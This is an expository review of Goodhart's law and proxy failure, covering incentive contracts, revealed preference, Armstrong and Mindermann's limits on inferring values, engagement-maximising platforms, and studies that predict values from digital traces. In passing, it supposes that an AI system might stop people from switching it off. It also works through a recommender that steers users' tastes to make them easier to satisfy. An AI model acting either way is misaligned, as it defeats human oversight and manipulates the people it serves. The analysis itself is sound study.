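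They also consider letting the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. If the robot might destroy a great deal of something the proxy omits for a negligible gain, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately. So they assume the robot is efficient, meaning it gives up features the proxy omits only to gain features it includes. The person then chooses the features with the highest *sensitivity* for the proxy. A feature's sensitivity is the true utility that an extra unit of resources spent on it would add. At (4, 2), beauty is four times as sensitive as happiness, so the person should make beauty the proxy. Small steps of this kind always help. If the proxy instead consists of the most and the least sensitive features, and the robot holds all the others fixed, the process converges on the best state.

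Neth replies that this requires the person to measure every feature and know how much each contributes to true utility, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Using several proxies at once has a milder version of this problem, because they may all omit whatever is hardest to measure. He still thinks the general idea is right, and that people can sometimes avoid proxy failure by replacing a proxy once it stops working.

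His own suggestion, "chill optimization", is for the person to maximise the best proxy available, stop if things start getting worse, and then look for a better proxy. Machine-learning researchers use a similar method called early stopping. On the path from (2, 2), this would end at about (4, 2) with a utility of 6, instead of 4.25. The person needs to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, not how high it is.

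Even this remedy may not be feasible. The damage might appear years later, or things might be getting worse for an unrelated reason, such as a natural disaster, while the proxy is doing some good. An institution may have legal reasons to continue, and an AI system might prevent anyone from switching it off. Neth considers the remedy plausible for public policy but doesn't claim it reaches the best state or even guarantees an improvement.

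Neth concludes that anyone who wants to make decisions by maximising something faces a dilemma. A utility function that includes everything of value is too complicated to write down, and one simple enough to write down will be a proxy. He applies this to cost-benefit analysis, effective altruism and policies that aim only at GDP, and sees it as one reason value capture, in which a simple metric distorts a person's own values, is often bad. The argument is strongest when people maximise a single fixed measure for a long time. A government that looks at GDP alongside life expectancy and revises its plans every few years is already doing some of what he recommends.

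### Paying people for part of their work

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function with an employment or business contract. Such contracts usually leave things out because a complete one would be impossible or too expensive to write. Sometimes the parties leave gaps on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more, much as the person in the model replaces the proxy.

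Economists worked out what such gaps imply for pay long before anyone applied the idea to AI. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills.

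In the model, a teacher divides their effort between teaching basic skills, which the test measures, and teaching higher-level thinking, which nothing measures. Each extra hour of effort is more tiring than the last. If the test is accurate, the best bonus for an extra hour's worth of basic skills is B₁ − kB₂, where B₁ is the value of that hour, B₂ is the value of an hour spent teaching higher-level thinking, and k is the number of hours the teacher takes from higher-level thinking for each hour added to basic skills.

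If an hour spent teaching basic skills is worth £10, an hour spent teaching thinking is worth £8, and each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour on thinking, the best bonus is 10 − 0.5 × 8 = £6. If it displaces a full hour, the best bonus is £2. If thinking is also worth £12 instead of £8, the formula gives −£2, a penalty for good results. A teacher could avoid that penalty by letting scores fall, so the school does best to pay no bonus, even though the test is accurate and basic skills are valuable. But if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, the displacement is negative and the best bonus is more than £10. When the test is noisy and the teacher dislikes risk, the best bonus is smaller, because the school has to compensate the teacher for an unpredictable income.

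Holmstrom and Milgrom describe an extreme case in which a flat fee is the best way to pay for home repairs. A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. The example assumes that the builder will happily do a certain amount of work for a flat fee, that an hour is equally tiring whichever part of the job it goes to, and that the job is worthless without any attention to detail. Under a flat fee, the builder doesn't mind how the hours are divided and can follow the homeowner's wishes. With any bonus for speed, however small, an hour spent on speed pays better than an hour on detail, so the builder spends no time on detail. A flat fee is therefore best even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

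The unmeasured part of the builder's job has fallen to its lower bound, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Unlike the robot in that model, the builder will do some good work without a bonus. Weak incentives make sense for people who have other reasons to work well, but they don't create such reasons in a robot whose only goal is the proxy.

Besides changing pay, an employer can change how tasks are divided between jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it can help to put the easily measured tasks into one job and the others into another, so that one teacher earns bonuses for teaching basic skills while a second, on a fixed salary, teaches thinking. An employer can also restrict competing activities. The model implies stricter limits on private business at work for a bureaucrat on a fixed wage than for a salesperson on commission, who already has a financial reason to spend office hours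 selling.

Some facts about real contracts fit the model. Fast-food chains such as McDonald's let franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, yet the managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Franchisees have a reason to protect the restaurant's long-term value because they benefit from it, while a manager on commission might neglect it. In the electronics industry, firms were more likely to employ their own sales staff where they found individual sales hard to measure. These facts are evidence about which contracts firms choose, but they don't establish that stronger incentives would have made the unmeasured work worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge, for example, that home-repair contracts may lack deadlines just because customers keep changing the design.

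### Whether every proxy comes under this pressure

A robot and a builder both drop whatever the proxy omits. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that the pattern is far more general. They argue that when a "regulator" with a goal rewards or selects "agents" according to an imperfect proxy, this always creates a pressure that makes the proxy a worse approximation of the goal.

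John and colleagues open with an example that resembles the cobra story. In Hanoi in 1902, French officials paid for rats' tails, and people soon began to see live rats with no tails. Some residents also bred rats, and when the scheme ended they released them and the rat population surged. John and colleagues apply the same terms to peahens, which choose mates by their displays, and to the brain, where habits compete for a reward signal such as dopamine. The agents don't need to have intentions, but they do need more than one way to produce the proxy.

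John and colleagues use "proxy failure" for any divergence between proxy and goal, and they stress that the divergence is often partial. They claim only that the pressure to diverge is always present and that a proxy will diverge unless something in the system counteracts it, not that every proxy ends up doing harm. This makes the theory hard to test. If a measure stays accurate for decades, as Campbell thought the cost-of-living index might, they can say that something must have counteracted the pressure. The theory would be more informative if they could identify that counteracting factor before seeing whether the proxy stayed accurate.

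The journal printed replies alongside the article. Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, thinks the account is still not fully general, and that whether a proxy fails depends on how wide a view of the system one takes. A habit of eating sugar, for instance, might count as a success for the brain's reward system but a failure for the person's health. Watve (2024), in *Proxy failure in academia*, thinks proxy failure in universities is worse than the article suggests, because different players there drive one another's proxy failures and outsiders exploit those failures. Kapeller, Pühringer and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy failures in practice*, add cases from the sociology of science and think the concept can sharpen applied research if researchers use it with care.

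Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) see a trade-off between a proxy's legibility, or how easily people can read and use it, and its fidelity to what it stands for. This affects anyone choosing a proxy for human values. A single well-being score out of ten is easier to use than a long interview, but it leaves out more. They think the trade-off contributes to poor measurement in psychology, which supplies most of the questionnaires researchers use to check behavioural traces.

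Ainslie (2024) questions an assumption in all the models above, that the goal remains the same while people pursue the proxy. He argues that the reward process is more flexible than most people recognise, so how legible the proxies for an abstract goal are shapes the goal itself. Someone who takes up running for their health and counts every step may come to care about the count. If so, comparing the proxy with what the person values now could make the proxy look better than it is, because it helped to form those values.

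## Whether behaviour can reveal values in principle

The models in the last two sections all contain a true quantity that the modeller knew. Nobody knows in advance what a real person values, so checking a proxy for those values means either asking people or watching what they do. Many economists have thought that watching is better.

### The case for watching what people do

Economists once explained choices by the pleasure people expected from them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so economists should use only the order in which people rank things. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed dropping mental states altogether and defining preference by choice. On this view, someone who takes A when they could have had B has, by definition, revealed a preference for A.

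The theory can be tested, because choices can contradict one another. Suppose a shopper spends £10 a week on coffee and tea. In the first week coffee costs £2 and tea £1, and the shopper buys four coffees and two teas. In the second week the prices swap, and the shopper buys two coffees and four teas. Each week the other basket would have cost only £8. The shopper has therefore preferred each basket to the other, which no single ranking allows.

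Choices also require people to give something up. A tenant might pay an extra £300 a month to live near an elderly parent, while anyone can tick "family is very important to me" on a survey for free. Survey respondents forget things, flatter themselves and guess what the researcher hopes to hear. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites evidence that even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values.

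The argument that people reveal their values by what they give up is much stronger for the tenant than for most behavioural traces. A "like" takes a fraction of a second. Someone who scrolls for forty minutes gives up more time, but spends it a few seconds at a time and may never have chosen the total. Spending money does not guarantee a considered choice either. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods.

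Samuelson defined preference by choice, but most economists did not follow him, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he may have changed his mind. Economists now mostly treat preferences as mental and choices as evidence of them. Anyone who uses behaviour as a proxy needs only this weaker claim, but then has to say how good the evidence is.

### What else goes into a choice

The economist Amartya Sen criticised the behavioural approach in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and *Rational Fools* (1977). He objected that economists expected a single ranking to describe a person's choices, interests, welfare and idea of what they ought to do. Peter and Schmid (2005) explain in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* that his argument depends on distinguishing self-interest from two other motives, sympathy and commitment.

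Suppose a nurse agrees to an extra shift. She might want the money, which would be self-interest. She might be unhappy at the thought of patients waiting and feel better if she helps them, which would be sympathy. Or she might think she ought to work the shift even though she expects to be worse off for it, which would be commitment. The hospital's rota records the same shift in each case.

If we say a worker must have preferred a shift because she chose it, we are treating everything she does as maximising her own utility by definition. Sen calls this "definitional egoism", according to a summary of *Rational fools*, and it requires only that people's choices be consistent. Under that definition, we can't learn from the rota whether the shift was good for her.

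Choices also depend on beliefs. Someone who watches a cookery video to the end may have expected a recipe that never came. Choices depend on constraints too, so a person who can't afford fresh fruit won't buy it however much they like it. And some choices are habits, such as opening the same app every morning. The philosopher Francesco Guala takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many underlying causes. Berneman (2016), in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that choices would not reveal preferences even if we knew the person's beliefs.

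Researchers can address some of these problems by correcting a person's false belief or giving them more money, then seeing whether they choose differently. One might hope that enough observations of this kind would eventually settle what someone values.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann show that even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour would not reveal their values, at least without further assumptions. They imagine an observer who knows the person's *policy*, which is exactly what the person would do in every situation. The observer tries to split the policy into a *reward function* and a *planner*. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person values it. The planner is the procedure, including its biases, that turns those values into actions. A pair fits the policy if applying the planner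 to the reward function produces it.

Suppose someone scrolls through videos for 40 minutes every evening. At least four pairs fit:

| What the person values | How the person decides | Predicted scrolling |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes of videos | Does what they value most | 40 minutes |
| 10 minutes of videos, then sleep | Tries to stop after 10 minutes but fails | 40 minutes |
| Nothing | Scrolls for 40 minutes whatever they value | 40 minutes |
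| Avoiding videos | Always does what they value least | 40 minutes |

Someone who scrolls through videos every evening may enjoy it or may be failing at self-control, and watching for another hundred evenings won't show which. If the person installs an app that blocks videos after 10 minutes, failed self-control looks more likely, but an observer could still claim that this person enjoys both scrolling and installing blockers. It can be proved that for any reward function, there is a planner (a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour) that ignores it and outputs the observed behaviour, so behaviour alone can't rule out any values.

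Most of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper explains why choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not reveal their values. Each explanation pairs a reward function with a planner, and they measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. One pair has a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward. Given the shortest program that describes the behaviour, this pair takes only a few more lines. No pair that fits the behaviour can be much shorter than that program, because the pair itself generates the behaviour. The absurd pair is therefore about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour can be.

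Simplicity can't even distinguish someone's values from their exact opposite. If we reverse the sign of every value and have the planner pursue the reverse of whatever it is given, the two changes cancel. The behaviour stays the same, and the program gets only slightly longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the pair most of us would consider reasonable is more complicated than the absurd ones. The reasonable pair would have to specify the size of every bias, including why the irrelevant numbers in the social security experiment seem to influence bids for chocolate more than bids for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a bias, although people from different cultures disagree about this and one person may change their mind. How complicated a pair is also depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the reasonable pair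 is a single character, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to languages in which a few basic operations are short.

People often agree in their guesses about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that we could not have got these beliefs from observation alone, and compare this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

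The theorem therefore rules out inferring values without any assumptions about how people decide, though few people attempt this. It still matters in practice, because the usual assumptions are doubtful. Many programs that infer values from behaviour assume that people choose what they want, apart from random slips. If someone means to spend 10 minutes on something but spends 40 every evening, the mistake isn't random, and such a program will conclude that they want to spend 40.

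Information about how a decision was made can help reveal the values behind it. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one possible hand would beat hers, but Bob is betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he will probably win. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner. Even then, we would be assuming that a variable named "cards" represented the cards.

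### A user with two selves

If we assume a particular kind of irrationality, we can work out when behaviour misleads. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) do this for online platforms in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it, although the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away. They assume the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so any failure comes from misreading behaviour and not from pursuing advertising money.

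In a model by Kleinberg and colleagues, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and sees one video after another. While the reflective self is interested, each video gives it an average value of v. Its interest continues after each video with probability q. Each video also has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight to the next one without considering whether to stop. They call p the content's "moreishness". Whatever else the user could do in the time one video takes is worth W.

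The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) videos on average. Once its interest has run out, the user stays for another p/(1 − p) on average, which bring no value and still cost W each. This gives:

Average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

A user who expects a negative net value never opens the app.

To put numbers on the 40-minute session, suppose each video lasts a minute, with v = 5 and W = 1. Ana has q = 30/31 and p = 0.9, so she wants 31 videos on average and then stays for another 9. Her net value is 4 × 31 − 9 = 115. Ben has q = 0.9 and p = 30/31, so he wants 10 videos on average and then stays for another 30. His net value is 4 × 10 − 30 = 10. Both average 40 minutes, and swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, so a platform with a perfect log of every session couldn't tell Ana from Ben.

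Suppose the platform now tries out content of increasing moreishness on someone who, like Ben, wants 10 videos:

| Moreishness (p) | Minutes watched | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.91 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.968 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.976 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when content varies only in its moreishness (how strongly it tempts users to keep consuming it), the content with the highest engagement always has a net value of zero to the user. Engagement can rise fivefold as that value falls to zero, and then the user quits without warning.

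Content that is more moreish can also be better. If v rises with moreishness p, as in v = 5 + 2.5p, the user does best at p = 0.8, watching for 14 minutes with a net value of 56. Up to that point, engagement is a good guide to net value. If the platform keeps maximising engagement beyond it, the user ends up watching for about 75 minutes with a net value of about zero.

Engagement can be misleading even when users have no impulsive self (p = 0). Suppose a 10-minute tutorial with v = 5 becomes a 20-minute one with v = 2, because the useful parts are further apart. Net value falls from 40 to 20 while engagement doubles. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it is either more moreish than the best content, or it holds the user's interest for longer but is worth less per video.

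They also show when engagement is safe to maximise. If p never exceeds 0.1 and v always lies between 4.9 and 5.1, the user's loss is at most about 2.6 by their formula, out of a best possible value of around 40. A platform can't confirm from session lengths that it meets these conditions.

### Data that would separate the two users

A survey after each session could distinguish Ana from Ben, even if the answers were noisy. With the numbers above, Ana's average net value is about 20 after a 10-minute session and 334 after a 100-minute one. Ben's is about 15 after 10 minutes and −29 after 100. The platform needs to learn only whether long sessions leave a user more or less satisfied than short ones, which is much easier than measuring how much each session was worth. It could also ask users how long they had meant to stay. Ben would say 10 minutes, and the difference of 30 directly measures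 moreishness.

Other behaviour can help too. If a change makes the remaining users stay longer but leads fewer people to open the app, that is a warning sign, and a platform that reports only average session length will miss it. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest inserting reminders to take a break, which give users who were merely hooked a chance to leave, while those who are still interested should carry on. Or the platform could make videos play automatically and see which kinds gain most. If celebrity gossip gains far more than science, it is probably more moreish.

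These tests work only because someone has already assumed how a reminder or an autoplay feature affects each self. Kleinberg and colleagues say nobody can infer those effects from the data alone. The tests also treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual ones. That is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and a user who thinks they take life too seriously could reasonably reject it. The surveys have the weaknesses of any self-report, though a bias that affects every answer equally would not change the comparison between long and short sessions.

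### Whether there are true values to miss

Both selves in this model know what they want. A more radical argument, from work on AI systems that learn human values, is that people have no single set of true values for better measurement to find. To extract values from a person, we have to decide what physical system we are interpreting, in what circumstances to observe it, how to resolve conflicts between what the person says at different times, and how to extend the answer to situations they have never met. Different decisions give different values, and no set of decisions is uniquely correct. If this is right, every model of Goodhart's law relies on a true quantity that does not exist.

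The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can raise the setting by one and receive $10,000, but he can never lower it. Each increase adds negligible pain, so he keeps accepting. In the end he would give back all the money to return to 0. No ranking of the settings fits both his weekly choices and his final regret. Someone who keeps choosing to watch one more video, without ever having wanted to watch forty, is in a similar position.

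Many preferences are also incomplete. Someone who can't say whether they would rather live in a city or the country might find, on reflection, that only one answer fits everything else they care about, in which case there was something to discover. But reflection might lead to either answer, depending on where it started, or the person might be unable to compare the two at all. The argument against true values is strongest if much of what we care about is like these last two cases.

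One reply is that these arguments show only that values are hard to find. Establishing that no set of goals describes a person well enough to be useful would take a further argument. Another reply is that the theorems about Goodhart's law assume a true quantity because that is the most favourable case for the proxy. If a proxy can fail even when a true quantity exists, the absence of one doesn't make the proxy safer.

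Someone who doesn't assume that people have a single set of true values can still say that a proxy has failed badly, but may be unable to say which of two fairly good proxies is better. Suppose a nurse plans to watch twenty minutes of comedy and watches ninety. She has done badly by her plan, by her need for sleep, and probably by her own opinion the next morning. If she had watched for twenty-five, she might have done badly by some of these standards but not others, and there might be no fact about whether it was too long.

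### When the metric becomes the value

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a different difficulty, *value capture*. A person starts with values that are rich and hard to put into words, then enters a setting that offers a simple version of them, usually a number. Gradually, the person comes to reason in terms of the simple version instead. Suppose a man takes up walking for his health and to see more of an old friend. A year later he no longer walks with her because she is too slow, and he paces his kitchen late at night to reach 10,000 steps. As Ainslie's argument implies, the step count now looks like an excellent proxy for what he values, but only because he has changed to fit it.

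People's values change all the time, often for the better. Someone who began counting steps for a discount may come to love walking, and it would be odd to call that love less real because a wristband prompted it. Nguyen is worried specifically about value capture, in which people stop adjusting their values to their own experience and adopt a version that an institution designed for its own purposes, such as easy comparison. This explains why someone who paces the kitchen to raise a step count seems to have lost something, while the person who came to love walking does not, but it relies on a judgement about how values ought to change.

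In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can alter what a person does. The person's behaviour afterwards can't show whether they are rationally pursuing new values or still have their old values and the machine has overridden their choices. The two propose to call an action an override if it puts people in a situation where what they do scores badly by their own values. But to apply this definition, we first have to decide which values are the person's own. Oddly, the definition also counts failing to make someone perfectly rational as an override.

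They also show why a machine that maximises its best estimate of a person's values might cause such a change. Suppose a recommender can satisfy a user's present tastes to a value of 10, or steer the user towards tastes that are much easier to satisfy. Steering is worth 9 if the present tastes are the user's real values, and 50 if the new tastes count as real. Even if the recommender gives the second possibility a probability of only 5%, steering has an expected value of 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 50 = 11.05, which is more than 10, so the recommender steers the user.

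A researcher who suspects value capture can measure what people care about before they first see the metric, then compare any later changes with those in similar people who never see it. This would show whether the metric changed their values. To find out whether the change made them better off, the researcher would have to measure their welfare separately.

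## How well digital traces predict personality and personal values

Most of what psychologists know about people's values comes from asking them. Questionnaires take time and fewer people now agree to answer surveys, whereas phones and websites record behaviour all day at almost no cost. Researchers have therefore tested whether a computer can predict someone's questionnaire answers from those records alone.

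### How a validation study works

Researchers recruit people who agree to answer a questionnaire and share their records. They train a model on most of these people's data to predict the answers from the records. They then give the model only the records of the remaining people and compare its predictions with those people's answers.

The test has to use new people because, with thousands of websites to choose from, some of the patterns will be coincidences. Suppose three participants visit a fishing tackle website and all score high on benevolence. A model that treats visiting the site as a sign of benevolence will be right about those three, but probably no better than a guess about the next visitor.

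The answers also have to come from outside the records. If researchers label people as lonely because they post about loneliness, then train a model to predict that label from the same posts, the model will learn only to recognise posts about loneliness. Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026), in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*, recommend linking people's records to separately measured outcomes, partly to reduce this circularity.

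### A month of websites and apps

*Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours* (Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues, 2017) used questionnaires and a month of digital records from 7,633 people in the United States. Of these, 5,008 shared their desktop browsing and 2,625 shared their phone browsing and app use. To protect privacy, the researchers stored only the name of each website, so reading Wikipedia articles about prayer looked the same as reading about motorcycles. They counted an app as in use whenever it was open on the screen, even if nobody was touching it.

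Participants answered one of Schwartz's questionnaires, which covers ten personal values, and another on five "moral foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For each attribute, Kalimeri and colleagues split people at the median into "high" and "low" groups. This makes the groups about equal in size but discards a lot of information. Someone just above the median for tradition gets the same label as the most traditional person in the sample, but a different label from someone just below the median who gave nearly identical answers.

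The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of several hundred decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about which sites and apps a person used and how often. The researchers split the participants into five groups and tested the model on each group in turn, after training it on the other four.

The model predicted gender very well, with an AUROC of 0.90. It did less well on ethnicity (0.74), parenthood (0.72) and age (0.71), and worse still on most morals and values. Other studies report correlations, so it helps to convert between the two. If the model's predictions and the questionnaire scores both follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, a median split gives

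AUROC = 0.5 + (2/π) × arcsin(r/√2)

with the angle in radians. The table gives the best AUROC that Kalimeri and colleagues obtained for each attribute and the correlation it corresponds to.

| Attribute | Best AUROC | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Authority | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Loyalty | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Care | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Fairness | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Universalism | 0.62 | 0.26 |
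| Hedonism, tradition | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Achievement, conformity | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Power, security, stimulation | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Self-direction | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Benevolence | 0.56 | 0.13 |

The first five rows are moral foundations and the rest are Schwartz's values. With an AUROC of 0.60, a model that labelled the top half of its predictions "high" would classify roughly 57% of people correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Even these figures slightly overstate the models' accuracy, because each is the best of four models, which used desktop sites, mobile sites, apps, or mobile sites and apps together. For benevolence, the four AUROCs ranged from 0.50, which is no better than guessing, to 0.56.

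Kalimeri and colleagues also predicted four broader groups of values, but their background and methods sections swap the definitions of two of them. In Schwartz's theory, self-transcendence combines universalism and benevolence, while self-enhancement combines power and achievement. They probably computed the scores correctly, because eBay, the app that best predicted low self-transcendence, also predicted low benevolence and low universalism. Swapping the scores would not change how predictable the two groups look, since the best AUROC was 0.59 for both.

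When they tested their most active desktop users, adding websites beyond about 40 made little difference to the predictions, although they had expected longer records to improve them. More of the same kind of record may therefore not help much, but full page addresses might.

### Values and personality compared

Kalimeri and colleagues also suggested that people express morals more clearly in words than in their choice of websites. *Understanding individuals' personal values from social media word use* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2014) had already tried to predict values from the words of people who posted on the discussion site Reddit. Kalimeri and colleagues report that this study also split people at the median, and that its best AUROCs ranged from 0.56 for self-enhancement to 0.61 for hedonism and for openness to change. Two very different kinds of trace gave nearly the same weak result,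 so a lack of text is probably not the main reason that values are hard to predict.

Personality seems somewhat easier to predict than personal values. Psychologists usually describe it with the "Big Five" traits. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* (Panfilova and Turdakov, 2024) summarises a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, which pooled earlier studies that compared predictions from social media with questionnaire scores. The correlations were 0.40 for extraversion, 0.39 for openness to experience, 0.35 for conscientiousness, 0.33 for neuroticism and 0.29 for agreeableness. A second meta-analysis, by Marengo and Montag in 2020, found an average correlation of about 0.3. After a median split, correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 would give AUROCs of about 0.63 to 0.68, compared with at most 0.62 for the ten values in the table.

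The best-known studies used Facebook Likes, the pages and posts that people had clicked to show approval. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) reported correlations of 0.29 to 0.43 for the Big Five personality traits. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared predictions from Likes with people's judgments. The predictions could be more accurate than those judgments and still be only modestly accurate, since people may not be very good at judging personality either. According to Kalimeri and colleagues, the 2015 study also tried to predict Schwartz's values, but the scores were low and appeared only in the supplementary information.

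The difference likely arises because some traits produce more activity that a computer can count. Extraverts comment, post and add friends. Kalimeri and colleagues point out that fairness can take many forms depending on the situation. Benevolence, which Schwartz defines as concern for the people close to you, may leave no digital trace, for example when someone sits with a sick friend and their phone is in another room.

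Even concrete behaviour can be hard to detect in a trace. *Measuring adolescents' well-being* (Sivak and Smirnov, 2020) compared what 144 pupils at a Moscow school posted on the social network VK with surveys and daily reports about their mood and sleep. The share of a pupil's posts written between 1 and 5 a.m. correlated at only 0.2 with how often they went to bed after 1 a.m. A pupil who posts at 3 a.m. is awake, but one who doesn't post may be awake too, reading or playing a game. Most traces have this asymmetry because they record only some of what people do.

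Similarly, only 5.6% of pairs who were friends on VK were also friends according to the survey, and the figure was only 21% for pairs who liked every second post. Sivak and Smirnov concluded that such traces can supplement surveys but not replace them.

### Whether newer models do better

Some later studies report much higher numbers. Panfilova and Turdakov list neural networks that classified people on the Big Five with accuracies of 82%, 85% and, in one case, 89% to 94%. Accuracy is the share of people whom the model puts in the correct category, so if 90% of the people in a sample belong to one category, a model that puts everyone in it will be 90% accurate. This is why Kalimeri and colleagues used AUROC, which would give that model 0.5.

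If each category held half the people and the test used new people, 90% accuracy would require predictions to correlate with questionnaire scores at about 0.95, which is hard to believe. When Sivak and Smirnov's pupils retook the questionnaires at the end of the four months, their two scores correlated at 0.73 for depression and 0.82 for anxiety. With a reliability of 0.82, even a perfect measure of the underlying trait would correlate with the questionnaire at only 0.91 (the square root of 0.82). Unless personality questionnaires are much more reliable than this, the 90% figures must come from an easier test, such as one with unequal categories or with some test data leaked into training. They aren't evidence that prediction has improved since the meta-analyses.

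Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, trained a language model to recognise Schwartz's values in Reddit posts. When it ranked posts by how relevant they were to a value, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.51 with those of three human annotators, whose agreement with one another was 0.63. The model is therefore not far behind a person at interpreting posts, but even a perfect interpretation would be limited to what people had chosen to write.

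People's posts can differ greatly from their behaviour. Gligorić, Đorđević and West (2022), in *Biased Bytes*, compared photographs of food on Twitter in Switzerland with photographs from an app in which volunteers logged everything they ate. Cake was 12 times more frequent on Twitter, and bread was 2.5 times more frequent in the app. Some of the gap may exist because Twitter and the app had different users. But even for the same type of food, such as pizza, viewers judged the Twitter version tastier, less healthy and larger. A better image-recognition system would count the cakes on Twitter more accurately, but it would not correct for the difference between what people post and what they eat.

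### What the predictions depend on

Unreliable questionnaires make real relationships look weaker, but this explains little of the weak results. In Kalimeri and colleagues' survey, the model predicted benevolence worst, although the questions about it had a reliability of 0.81. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation for benevolence only from 0.13 to 0.15. The questions about tradition were less consistent with one another, with a reliability of 0.60, and the same correction raises the correlation for tradition from 0.22 to 0.29.

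It is harder to know whether the questionnaire measures the right thing. Researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from all their ratings, because some people rate everything as important. The scores therefore measure priorities, so someone who rates every value 7 out of 7 gets the same profile as someone who rates every value 2. A person who wants to appear devout may also give devout answers on the questionnaire and post about church. The trace and the questionnaire would then agree, but both might be measuring how the person wants to be seen.

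The prediction may also come from demographics. Kalimeri and colleagues' model predicted whether a person was under or over 49 with an AUROC of 0.86, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.76 with age. If older people tend to care more about tradition, with a correlation of 0.3, then a model that detected only age would have a correlation with tradition of about 0.3 × 0.76 = 0.23, and an AUROC of 0.60. Kalimeri and colleagues found the same AUROC for tradition.

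Their lists of the most informative sites and apps suggest that this is part of the explanation. Using Snapchat was a sign of placing little value on tradition and being open to change, but also of being between 18 and 24. Visiting the website of AARP, an American organisation for older people, was a sign of caring about security and of being between 55 and 64. Other items, such as a Bible app for purity and the petition site change.org for care, look more like direct evidence of morals or values.

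A digital trace may predict someone's values only because it reveals their age. In that case, it would be simpler to ask for their date of birth, and the prediction will be wrong about traditional 20-year-olds and untraditional 70-year-olds. Researchers could measure how much the trace adds by comparing the model with one that uses only age, gender, education and similar facts. Kalimeri and colleagues compared different kinds of trace with one another, which doesn't show how much they add to those facts. In the meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, adding demographic information improved predictions of agreeableness and neuroticism, so some published figures for "digital footprints" partly reflect information that didn't come from behaviour.

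A trace also depends on the design of the platform that records it. In *TED-On*, Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019) adapted for digital traces a framework that survey researchers use to classify errors. They separate errors in measuring an attribute from errors in generalising to a population. The measurement errors include "platform affordances error", which arises when a site's features or norms influence what people do there. Facebook, for example, suggests "people you may know", so a user's number of friends partly measures how well the suggestions work.

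In Kalimeri and colleagues' study, the ten best predictors of openness to change included an emergency alerts app and an app for turning a phone on the Sprint network into a Wi-Fi hotspot. Whether someone has these apps probably depends more on their phone and contract than on their values. If Sprint replaced the hotspot app, the model would become less accurate even though nobody's values had changed.

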